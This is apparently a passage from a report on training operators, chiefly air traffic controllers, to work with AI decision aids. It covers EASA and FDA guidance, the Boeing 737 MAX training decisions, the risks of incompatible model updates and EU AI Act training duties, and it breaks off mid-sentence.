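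The developer and provider need to agree before release not to change the model, threshold or display after the trial without consulting the trainers. A higher threshold, for example, would mean fewer false marks but more missed conflicts, so a course written for the old setting would already be wrong when the adviser entered service. Later updates raise the same problem.

### EASA's provisions on training

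Five provisions in EASA's concept paper bear directly on this work. The "applicant" is whoever seeks approval for the system.

| Provision | Who acts | What the provision asks for |
|---|---|---|
| CO-01 | Applicant | Identify the people who will use the system, their roles and responsibilities, and their expected expertise, including the training the design assumes |
| ET-07 | Applicant | Identify the new skills they will need and close any training gaps |
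| ET-08 | Applicant | Assess the risk that they will lose skills, and reduce it through a training needs analysis and training |
| ORG-07 | Organisation | Adapt training processes to AI, including the competences required and the syllabus |
| ORG-08 | Organisation operating the system | Ensure that users' licences and certificates take account of AI |

CO-01 is valuable because it puts assumptions in writing while designers can still act on them, but those assumptions may be wrong. An applicant could state that controllers will have had basic instruction in AI when, if IFATCA is right, they have had none. ET-07 helps expose such gaps because EASA suggests identifying the new skills by comparing past working practice with what the AI system will require. EASA then expects theory, practical training and a period of mentoring on the job. For the conflict adviser, an experienced colleague might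 sit beside the controller for the first few shifts.

Under another objective, CO-05, applicants should document how they took users' views into account. The suggested way to comply is to involve users' representatives in planning, design, validation and approval. Together with CO-01, this gives controllers a chance to correct a false assumption before the software depends on it.

ET-08 covers skills that controllers already have. EASA suggests preserving them through practice in a controlled environment and testing them at the end of the programme. It expects stricter measures for collaborative systems (Level 2B) than for cooperative ones (Level 2A), but in ET-08 it gives no comparable guidance for a Level 1B tool such as the adviser. That test would also come too early to detect skills that fade over a year of use.

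The two ORG provisions divide the subject matter sensibly, with general elements in the initial training for each licence and device-specific elements in the training for a particular use. A trainee controller would learn how fitted models differ from written rules, and a qualified controller would learn at their own control centre that the adviser targets a passing distance of 7 miles. A provider can write the second course itself but cannot change a national licence, so ORG-08 depends on regulators as well. EASA also wants awareness training for instructors, examiners, inspectors and top management. This training matters for top managers because they decide whether a new tool will be used to raise the traffic limit.

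These objectives are not binding yet. EASA describes them as a first usable set and says they are not definitive or detailed guidance. They also apply only to models that developers train by supervised or unsupervised learning and freeze before approval. This excludes reinforcement learning, the method used for one of the MAHALO conflict solvers.

EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft set of specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act. It intends the draft as a framework that can extend to all of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says the framework addresses human oversight and the expertise that industry and authorities will need. It also rules out learning during operation for now, so a model can change only through a controlled and documented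 process. This helps trainers, because the adviser that controllers practise on will not change through use once they start work.

The themes of the five provisions appear to remain at this stage. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, slides that invite comments on the NPA, Waller places the competency gap (ET-07), the risk of de-skilling (ET-08) and the adaptation of training (ORG-07) alongside the AI Act's articles on risk management, transparency and human oversight.

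The general framework still has to be incorporated into the rules that controllers and their employers follow. EASA planned to do this through a second NPA in 2026. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists organisations that train controllers among those the rulemaking affects. In September 2026, EASA (2026) listed its recent AI publications for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities but did not include the second NPA. That month, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was still working to apply the framework to individual domains.

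EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA's announcement, it extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems, which may run with no person present. The guidance would therefore cover a conflict adviser trained by reinforcement learning.

In the conference paper, EASA now treats training as part of "a clear and workable human role", together with responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. An authority that asked this would not accept a training certificate as proof that a controller can do a job the design has made impossible.

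A separate reform could make the competence step easier. The EU has adopted Regulation 2025/2143, which, as EASA explains, introduces competency-based training and assessment for controllers. Examiners will judge whether a controller can do the job to a set standard, instead of counting hours or topics completed. A standard such as "spots an unmarked conflict four minutes ahead" would fit this approach much better than a syllabus entry such as "AI, two hours". In November 2026, Halldale's *Regulators Prepare for Controller Training Rule Changes* reported that EASA and EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe, were helping national authorities prepare.

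### How early training design should start

IFATCA wants controllers involved at every stage of an AI tool's development, including setting user requirements, defining training requirements before implementation, assessing risks and validating the system. It complains that controllers often join very late, for example in the simulator phase, when discussion of whether they need the tool has already ended. Before any technical work begins, IFATCA wants several questions answered, including what knowledge and skills an operator needs to manage the technology in normal and abnormal situations.

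Kirwan (2025), of EUROCONTROL, places most of the training work later. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* sets out 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Eighteen of them concern competences and training, and these apply mainly from technology readiness level 7. At that level, on a nine-step scale of maturity, a prototype works in an operational setting and the design is largely stable.

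There are good reasons to wait until the system is built. A syllabus written for an early prototype would end up describing screens that no longer exist and the error rates of a model that has been replaced. Instructors would have to rewrite it several times, and some controllers might remember the wrong version. The errors that make the best simulator exercises also appear only once there is a system to test.

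However, delaying the whole analysis is risky. By level 7, the display, the division of tasks and probably the business case have all been settled based on what the designers believed about controllers. If the checks take 40 seconds instead of 20, it is better to find out before those decisions are made.

The two positions conflict less than their dates suggest, because they concern different products. IFATCA wants early *requirements*, which state what controllers will have to know and do. Most of the work that makes sense from level 7 is on the *course*, including its lessons, exercises and tests. Kirwan's framework also starts with human-centred design, which gives controllers input before the training requirements apply. It makes sense to begin the first three steps of the analysis alongside the first concept of operations and revise them at each design review. The syllabus and scenarios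 can wait for a stable design, but a trainer should take part from the beginning, with the authority to report that a task cannot be taught.

Kirwan's team tried the requirements on three prototypes. One guides a pilot's attention after a startling event, another helps a crew choose a different airport, and the third takes over repetitive tasks from a controller who runs an airport tower remotely. The results suggest that design teams find the approach acceptable. But all three prototypes were at fairly early stages, so the trials probably tested the training requirements less than the other requirements.

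Kirwan also objects to using training to make up for poor design. In the paper's example, the calculations behind an AI assistant's advice can be so complex that no amount of theoretical instruction would let pilots follow them unless the designers add a layer of explanation. A provider that leaves out the explanation and adds a day of training on neural networks has spent money without solving the problem. This also supports IFATCA's timing, because the objection can make a difference only while someone can still change the design.

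Experience may not correct mistakes in time. Kirwan recalls that electronic cockpit displays, the last radical change in the relationship between crews and machines, at first brought a spate of accidents in which automation played a part. AI is developing faster, which leaves less time to learn from each generation of tools.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company sets the amount of training before it has finished the design. The system at the centre of the case, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional automation that followed written rules and involved no machine learning.

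The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that thousands of pilots already flew. When a manufacturer introduces such a version, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training pilots need on what has changed, known as difference training. Its guidance defines five levels of this training.

| Level | How pilots learn about the difference |
|---|---|
| A | They read about it, for example in a bulletin or a revised manual page |
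| B | They take aided instruction, such as a video or a computer-based lesson |
| C | They practise on a device that reproduces the system concerned |
| D | They practise manoeuvres on a more capable flight training device |
| E | They train in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself, usually for a new type rating (a separate qualification for that aircraft) |

Boeing aimed for no more than Level B training. This benefited airlines considerably, because pilots could move to the MAX after a short computer course without taking up scarce simulator time. The House of Representatives' transportation committee investigated the aircraft and reported in 2020 that Boeing had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

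A low training target can be reasonable. Pilots who fly two versions of an aircraft make fewer mistakes if the two behave alike, and removing a difference helps them more than explaining it. The target becomes dangerous when it influences what the manufacturer tells trainers about the differences that remain. According to the committee, Boeing staff discussed in 2013 how to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because that could increase certification work and training.

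Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The system pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, it worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, a high g-force and a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees.

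In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The limit on each stabilizer movement rose to about 2.5 degrees, and the system could act again after the pilot had countered it. The designers also removed the g-force condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could now trigger it. With these changes, a rarely used aid could repeatedly push the nose down shortly after take-off.

The training decision did not keep up with the system's design. According to US prosecutors' statement of facts, which Boeing accepted in 2021, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA in March 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA group responsible for training agreed, believing that MCAS operated only at high speed. That November, the technical pilot found in a simulator that it also operated at low speed, but he did not tell the group. In July 2017 the FAA set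 the training at Level B in a report that did not mention MCAS, and the airlines' manuals and courses also left it out.

In its safety analysis, Boeing meanwhile assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency, and respond correctly within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by simulating the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. The test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that came with a real failure. According to the House committee, one Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and considered the outcome catastrophic.

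In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. In March 2019 the same kind of failure occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The preliminary report indicates that the crew switched off the electric power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but could not move it by hand while the aircraft was flying so fast. They apparently switched the power back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

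The second crash supports Kirwan's objection more strongly than the first. By then MCAS was no longer secret and pilots had a written instruction, but the system still depended on one sensor, and pilots had to diagnose the problem quickly amid several alarms. Simulator practice might have helped the crew, but it would not have fixed the design fault.

When the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, it required changes to both the software and the pilot training. The new software compares readings from two sensors, acts only once for each event and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. Pilots also had to complete simulator training before flying the aircraft, a requirement Boeing had worked to avoid.

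For the conflict adviser, the equivalent mistake would be to promise managers a half-day course at the start and then let that promise limit the training analysis. If the developer later let the adviser send instructions to aircraft after one click, the course would have been planned for a different tool. A provider can guard against this by listing in advance the changes that reopen the analysis. The list should include any increase in what the tool can do without the operator, any removal of an input or cross-check, and any extension to new conditions. The 2016 redesign of MCAS would have met all three criteria.

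The legal case centred on training. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. They agreed to defer prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The technical pilot stood trial alone on fraud charges. The defence argued that Boeing's engineers had not told the pilot about the expansion of MCAS, and a jury acquitted the pilot in March 2022.

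In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the deal that December. In May 2025 the department instead reached an agreement not to prosecute, under which Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion. The judge criticised that agreement but dismissed the charge in November 2025, which left Boeing without a criminal conviction over what it had told the FAA about MCAS. Relatives of the victims asked an appeals court to intervene.

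## Updates that make earlier training wrong

A provider may train its controllers well on one version of the conflict adviser and then install another that makes mistakes in different situations. The controllers will keep checking the adviser where the old version was weak and relying on it where the old version was right. Their decisions can therefore get worse even if the new version is more accurate.

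Developers still have good reasons to update. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes dataset shift, the loss of accuracy when the data a model receives in use stop matching the data it learned from. This can happen when a hospital replaces its records software, or when news of a celebrity's rare illness brings in many more patients who fear they have it. For the conflict adviser, the cause could be a redesigned route network. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but even a small change to the training data can alter its answers considerably.

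### How a more accurate tool can do harm

Suppose a provider tests two versions of a tool on the same 1,000 cases. The old version gets 900 right. Its 100 errors are all in one recognisable kind of case, which operators learned about in training. They check only cases of that kind, correct all 100 errors and accept the tool's answers on the rest.

The new version is right on 940 cases. It fixes 85 of the old errors but gets 45 of the other 900 cases wrong. Nobody tells the operators, so they go on checking the same region.

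| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the region operators check | 100 | 15 |
| Errors in the cases they accept unchecked | 0 | 45 |
| All errors by the tool | 100 | 60 |
| Errors that nobody catches | 0 | 45 |

The tool makes 40 fewer errors, but 45 wrong answers now go uncaught, whereas none did before. Operators also spend their checking time on cases the tool now mostly gets right.

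Real operators would not catch every error, even in a region they check. If they catch a share *k* of the errors there, the old version leaves 100 × (1 − *k*) errors uncaught and the new one leaves 45 + 15 × (1 − *k*). The new version leaves more errors uncaught when *k* is above about 47%, and the difference grows as *k* rises. An unannounced update would therefore help operators who had learned little about the old version's weaknesses, but it can do more harm the better the original training worked.

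### An AI that changed halfway through a game

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this effect on people in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. The full study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, was published the same year. Workers hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played a game sorting box-like objects into defective and not defective with advice from an AI called Marvin. The researchers assigned the true answers at random, so the workers could learn when to believe Marvin but not how to sort the objects themselves.

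For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would have earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, a worker had to learn which kind of object Marvin got wrong. If Marvin failed on blue squares, for example, a worker who used the button only for blue squares would average 3.2 cents per object.

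The game lasted 150 rounds. After the 75th, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% in one of three ways. For one group, the weak spot stayed where it was. A second group got a compatible update, which shrank the weak spot without adding errors elsewhere, for instance from all blue squares to small blue squares. The third group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on some objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly.

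Compatible updates improved the teams' scores. After the incompatible update, teams scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because workers had to learn a new weak spot. But the same update would have helped a worker who had learned nothing and accepted every answer. That worker would now average 1 cent per object (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1).

Scores settled again as the workers adapted. But the workers saw the result of every decision immediately, whereas the conflict adviser misses only about one conflict in every 10,000 pairs of aircraft, so controllers could take months to notice that it was missing different kinds of conflict. The game was harder than air traffic control in another respect, because the workers could not judge the objects independently, while a controller can see both aircraft on the screen and judge the conflict. The groups differed only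 in the update they received, so the experiment does not show how much a warning or a briefing would have helped.

### Measuring and building compatible updates

Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

In the worked example, both versions are right on 855 of the old version's 900 correct cases, so compatibility is 855/900, or 95%. The new version gets the other 45 cases wrong, and these account for all the uncaught errors.

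The score weights every case equally, so it can hide new errors on the rare events a tool is meant to detect. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, the adviser correctly classified 9,949, including 19 of the 20 real conflicts. If an update catches the conflict the adviser used to miss but misses one it used to catch, accuracy is unchanged and overall compatibility is 99.99%, but compatibility on conflicts alone is 18/19, or 95%. A provider should therefore ask for a separate score for conflicts.

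A new error also does less harm if operators would check that case anyway. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a "locally compatible" update, which has to stay right only in cases where a particular user trusts the tool. They accept that a developer with many users can rarely track when each one trusts the tool, so the global score is the practical substitute.

To find out whether ordinary training produces compatible updates, they trained classifiers on 200 examples, trained new ones on 5,000 and compared the two.

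| Prediction | Method | AUROC, old and new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68, 0.72 | 72% |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59, 0.73 | 53% |
| Failure to repay a loan | Logistic regression | 0.72, 0.77 | 66% |
| Failure to repay a loan | Neural network | 0.70, 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68, 0.77 | 40% |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71, 0.84 | 76% |

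Every new classifier ranked cases better than the one it replaced, but got wrong at least 24% of the cases the old one had got right. The problem is probably smaller for a mature tool, because these old classifiers were weak. If a new classifier gets right only 40% of the cases the old one got right (a compatibility of 40%), it can match the old one's total number of correct decisions only if the old one was right at most 62.5% of the time. Retraining a good model on one more year of data should change its decisions much less.

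The cause lies in how developers train models. Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. The usual loss takes no account of the previous version, so a new error counts the same as an old one. Bansal and colleagues added a second term:

new loss = *L* + λ × *D*

*L* is the usual loss. *D* equals *L* in cases the old version got right and zero in all others. The developer chooses the weight λ. If λ is 0, training proceeds as usual. If λ is 1, a mistake in a case the old version got right counts double. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's outputs, but the new version then tends to copy the old mistakes too, unless the developer limits the imitation to cases the old version got right.

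In the researchers' tests, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss. Giving up accuracy for compatibility can be worthwhile. In the worked example, suppose the developer could offer a version that is right on only 930 cases but wrong on just 5 of the old 900. Operators with their old training would miss 5 errors instead of 45.

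Later work has tried to improve the trade-off by fitting updates to individual users. In one test in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), choosing the best variant for each user improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, but the gain was 3.9% for one user and 60.5% for another. These "users" were groups in a dataset, not people at work. If air traffic controllers had personal versions, two who shared a sector might get different advice about the same aircraft, and an instructor could not teach one set of limits to the whole class.

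Some updates cause this disruption without any benefit. Developers commonly accept an update whenever it scores higher on validation data, often the same data they used to choose it. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) examined this practice across five collections of tasks and found that 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better on fresh data. Among updates that gained half a percentage point or less on validation data, the share was 38% to 64%.

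Sunaryono proposes a gate that chooses the update on one part of the data, judges it on another and accepts it only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. However, the gate tests only whether the average gain is real. The update in the worked example could well pass, because its gain of four percentage points is real. A provider should therefore ask for a test of where the errors have moved as well as the gate.

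### Update opacity

Update opacity is an operator's inability to explain why the new version of a tool gives a different answer from the old one on the same input. Hatherley, who introduced the term, gives the example of a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after. The doctor enters the same information for both, but the tool suggests different diagnoses. The newer version's diagnosis is not necessarily right, and the doctor cannot find out from the tool why the answer changed.

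The usual explanation tools do not help much with updates because they describe only how the current version reached its answer. Hatherley suggests developing explanations that compare two versions, but expects these to be approximations that could make people overconfident and give them more to read.

One objection is that people change their minds too, and that medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about a change of advice, and that a single model can affect far more decisions than one expert. Changes in human guidance can also do harm, as they did early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when frequent and poorly explained changes to the rules on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. The comparison therefore better supports explaining changes to guidelines than leaving changes to software unexplained.

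Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, identify three ways in which the problem arises:

- The information does not exist in a usable form. The developer may have kept no proper record of the change, or may have deleted the old version, so nobody can run the two side by side.
- The information exists but does not reach the operator. It may sit in technical documents or in another department, or arrive after the decision.
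- The operator receives the information but cannot use it, because it is too technical, too long or too vague for the time available. The operator may also lack the authority to act on it, for example by getting a second opinion.

Better training can directly fix only the last of these. If the developer has deleted the old version, an instructor has nothing to teach from. A provider should therefore require the developer to keep old versions and supply the results of a case-by-case comparison.

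Ferrario and Hatherley also point out that an update need not change the model itself. A new threshold, data feed or screen layout can change the tool's answers or what they mean to the operator. For example, if the provider raises the conflict adviser's threshold, an unmarked pair is less likely to be safe than before.

Differences between sites can cause the same confusion even without a recent update. Hatherley describes a doctor who gets different diagnoses for identical patients at two hospitals because each hospital retrains its copy of the tool on local data. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model allows such local training. The deployer can plan training around an update's release date because the update affects everyone at a site together. A difference between sites affects only people who move, such as a temporary nurse or a controller on loan to another centre, and the permanent staff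 see nothing new. The receiving site should ask which version newcomers have used and teach them the differences before their first shift.

### What each remedy costs

No single remedy removes the problem, because the remedies act at different points between the developer's computer and the operator's decision.

| Remedy | Benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the model | Existing training stays correct while conditions stay the same | Known errors remain, and accuracy falls as conditions change |
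| Compatible updates | Fewer new errors where operators rely on the tool | Some accuracy, and extra work for the developer |
| Disclosure above a threshold | Operators learn about the changes that matter | Smaller changes go unannounced, and readers may not act on what they read |
| Difference training | Operators practise with the new errors | Instructor and simulator time, and a later release |
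| Renewed assessment | The deployer finds out whether operators have adapted | The most staff time, plus cover for anyone who fails |

Freezing the model looks safest in the worked example because no errors got through with the old version. But operators must then keep correcting its 100 errors, and the region where those errors occur may grow as conditions change. A sensible compromise is to freeze the adviser for six months at a time and release the changes together, so controllers relearn it twice a year instead of monthly. The provider would still need a quick way to release urgent safety fixes.

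Disclosure requires someone to decide which changes are worth mentioning. If operators got a message about every change, they would soon stop reading them. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a numerical rule for updates too small to count as a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act. The developer measures several properties of each version, such as its accuracy and how often it gives each recommendation. If *m*₀ stands for the measurements at first deployment and *m*ᵢ for those after update *i*, the developer tells users about the update when

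Δ(*m*₀, *m*ᵢ) > ε

where Δ is a measure of the distance between the two sets and ε is a threshold chosen for that particular use. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute differences.

An imagined tool that helps emergency doctors decide where to treat stroke patients illustrates the rule. New scanner software changes the images, so the developer retrains the model. Average performance improves slightly, but the tool now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors would see a banner on the screen instead of a long document: "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." One tap would open a summary, and auditors would get the full record. The developer could also log that each hospital had received the notice, in case someone later had to establish who knew about the change.

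Because the rule compares every version with the original, it can miss changes that controllers need to know about. Suppose the conflict adviser makes 10 marks an hour when it enters service, 14 after one update and 10 again after the next, and that the threshold for a notice is a change of 3. The first update triggers a notice, but the second does not because the rate is back to 10, even though controllers have just got used to 14. Comparing each version only with the previous one would miss gradual changes, since five updates that each added 2 marks an hour would never trigger a notice. It would be better to compare each version with the one controllers last learned about.

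The developer also has to measure compatibility, because the old and new versions can have almost identical averages even when errors have moved from cases that operators check to cases that they don't.

Even a well-written notice has limited effect. None of Skitka's briefings reduced missed events, so if the adviser misses a new kind of conflict after an update, controllers need practice as well as a notice.

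Assessment matters most after an update that makes earlier training wrong. Controllers who did well with the old version may be the slowest to adapt because they have the firmest habits, so old test results are a poor guide to how controllers will handle the new version.

### Notice, briefing or simulator session

For the conflict adviser, the choice should depend on what controllers have to do differently, not on the size of the software change. A complete rewrite may leave their work unchanged, while a change to one threshold can alter what every unmarked pair means.

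Before each release, the provider runs the old and new versions on the same recorded traffic, which the developer did not use for training. It lists every conflict that only one version caught and every proposal that changed. It then chooses the most demanding response that applies.

| Response | When to use it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, which each controller reads and confirms before the next shift | Controllers would do nothing differently, and the new version missed no conflict that the old one caught | The adviser runs faster, or catches a few more conflicts of a kind that controllers already check for |
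| Briefing of about 20 minutes, with recorded examples and questions | Controllers have to interpret the adviser differently but need no new skill | The target passing distance rises from 7 to 8 miles, or false marks double |
| Simulator session, followed by a test | The adviser misses a kind of conflict it used to catch, makes a new kind of bad proposal, or changes how controllers carry out a task | It no longer reliably catches departures climbing through another aircraft's altitude |

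Suppose the recordings contain 400 conflicts, of which the old version caught 380 and the new one caught 384. The case-by-case list shows that the new version caught 12 conflicts that the old one missed, but missed 8 that the old one caught. Six of those 8 involved climbing departures, for which controllers have learned to rely on the adviser, so the rule calls for a simulator session. Someone who saw only the totals in a release note might conclude that a notice is enough.

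The other two new misses have nothing obvious in common, so an instructor can include them as exercises but can't tell controllers what to look out for. If all 8 had been like this, training would have been the wrong remedy, and the provider should have asked the developer for a more compatible version. Even if the new version had missed none of the 380 conflicts, the true rate of new misses could still be as high as about 0.8% (at 95% confidence), so the provider should keep comparing the adviser's marks with live traffic after the release.

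This rule is not enough for some changes, such as letting the adviser send instructions to aircraft. As the 737 MAX showed, such changes should reopen the whole training needs analysis.

Simulator sessions also limit how often a provider can accept this kind of update. A centre with 100 controllers that can train four a day needs 25 working days, or five weeks. It should keep the old version running on every screen until the last controller has finished, then switch all the screens overnight. Switching desk by desk would leave some controllers moving between two versions during a shift. Controllers who trained in the first week will need a short reminder before the switch.

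### The FDA's change control plans

The most developed official scheme for planned updates comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and a manufacturer normally needs new permission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer to describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

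The current guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan's three parts describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The previous edition (December 2024) has the same structure and details what FDA expects manufacturers to do for users.

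Under that edition, the device's labelling, including its instructions, should state that the device contains machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer should describe what changed, how it tested the change and how well the device now performs. It should also explain how it will tell users about updates, for example through new instructions or a version history. The FDA advises against describing changes that have not yet reached the user's version, because this could confuse them.

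The provisions on training are weaker. The methods section should cover plans for communicating with users and training them "as appropriate", and the release procedures should provide "updated user training" if the change calls for it. The manufacturer proposes when training is needed, and the FDA reviews that proposal with the rest of the plan. The guidance gives no rule for choosing between a notice and a training session, and its recommendations are not binding. Before buying a device, a hospital can still ask which planned changes come with training and who will provide it.

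The testing provisions could reveal errors on cases that the earlier version got right. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which guards against gradual drift as well as sudden changes. But in the worked example, a manufacturer that compared only overall accuracy would report an improvement from 90% to 94% and might never count the 45 new errors. The FDA also expects manufacturers to tell users about differences in performance. Those disclosures would be much more useful if they included the compatibility score.

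The FDA also recommends that plans state whether an update will be the same everywhere or vary between sites, and that the labelling cover any site-specific changes. This helps a doctor who works at two hospitals if someone at the second hospital passes the information on.

A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need new permission. Manufacturers record smaller changes in their own files. A hospital should not assume that its staff won't notice a change because it was too small for FDA review, since the FDA doesn't choose which changes to review based on what staff would notice.

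### Tools built on models that are replaced every few months

Some companies build decision-support tools on another supplier's general-purpose models, which the supplier may replace every few months. The deployer then has little control over the timing, and the new model may be entirely different rather than a retrained version of the old one. Hatherley notes that written summaries of each update become impractical if updates are very frequent. With general-purpose models, even a few replacements a year could make them impractical.

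Most of the remedies are weaker when another company supplies the model. The tool's developer can freeze the model only for as long as the supplier keeps the old one available. The developer usually can't add a compatibility penalty to the training, because the supplier does the training. A change control plan is also poorly suited, because the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and a manufacturer can hardly specify a model that another company hasn't built yet.

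Measurement still works if the task is narrow. For the language model that summarises the last two hours in a sector for a controller coming on shift, the provider can keep a test set of 1,000 past shifts with checked summaries. Suppose the old model gets 970 right and its replacement gets 985, but the replacement gets 10 of the original 970 wrong. Compatibility is 960/970, or 99%, and errors have halved from 30 to 15. Yet the old model got 10 of those 15 summaries right, so controllers' experience with it would be a poor guide to most of the new model's errors.

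Time is the main obstacle. If comparing the models takes three weeks, preparing exercises takes one and simulator sessions take five, the provider needs nine weeks for each replacement. With a new model every 16 weeks, it would spend more than half the year preparing controllers for the next model. It could adopt only every second model, but then the supplier would have to keep each one running for at least 32 weeks, plus the nine weeks to prepare for its successor. The contract should include that commitment and give the provider access to the old and new models at the same time.

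Training should depend as little as possible on the model version. A list of the current model's weaknesses could be out of date within months, but checking the summary against the log, by hand or with conventional software, remains useful with any model. With such checks in place, most model replacements would need only a notice or a briefing.

When no practical check exists and an undetected error could bring two aircraft too close together, the provider should use a model it can freeze, even if a newer general-purpose model scores higher.

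## Legal duties to train operators

The law requires deployers to do only part of what has been described so far. In the EU, most of the training duties come from the AI Act. In the Act, "provider" means the developer, not an air navigation service provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It weakened one of the Act's training duties and postponed the others.

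### Article 4: AI literacy

The original Article 4 required developers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf. Under the new version, they must take measures that "support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints both versions.

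The duty therefore remains, but an organisation can now meet it by taking steps to train staff, whether or not they learn anything. If a hospital gives nurses a two-hour course and half of them still can't name a weakness of the sepsis tool they use, the hospital might have breached the old article but probably complies with the new one. The European Union explains in the preamble that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. That is a good reason to relax the duty for a small firm that uses a chatbot for its letters but a poor one for hospitals, and the new wording relaxes it for both.

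Article 4 never specified what training should cover. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm, without mentioning the limits of a particular tool, updates or how often to repeat the training. *AI literacy*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises organisations to consider the risks of the specific system and to offer refresher training as systems change, but it says the Act requires no certificate or standard course.

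Article 4 has applied since February 2025. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the European Commission's guidance said national authorities would start enforcing it on 3 August 2026. The same guidance said employers need not measure what their staff know, even under the stricter wording. Article 4 is not on the Act's main list of duties that carry an EU-wide maximum fine, so the penalty mostly depends on national law. Travers Smith's *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement* predicted that regulators would rarely pursue a lack of training on its own and would be more likely to treat it as an aggravating factor in other breaches. That prediction was based on the original text, and the amendment makes it more likely to prove correct.

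### Articles 13 and 14: what the developer must provide

The more useful duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that need an independent assessment under EU product law, such as many medical devices. The second is AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as the triage of emergency patients.

Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to supply instructions that cover its "capabilities and limitations of performance". The instructions must give the intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and any changes the developer planned at the time of the first assessment. Such instructions cover nearly everything an instructor needs to teach a tool's philosophy and limits.

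However, some of the most valuable items are conditional. The developer has to give information about the training data only "when appropriate", and could argue that this doesn't cover details such as how Epic dated the onset of sepsis. The instructions also go to the deployer, and nothing in Article 13 ensures that they reach a nurse.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. As European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the developer must supply the system in such a way that these people are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

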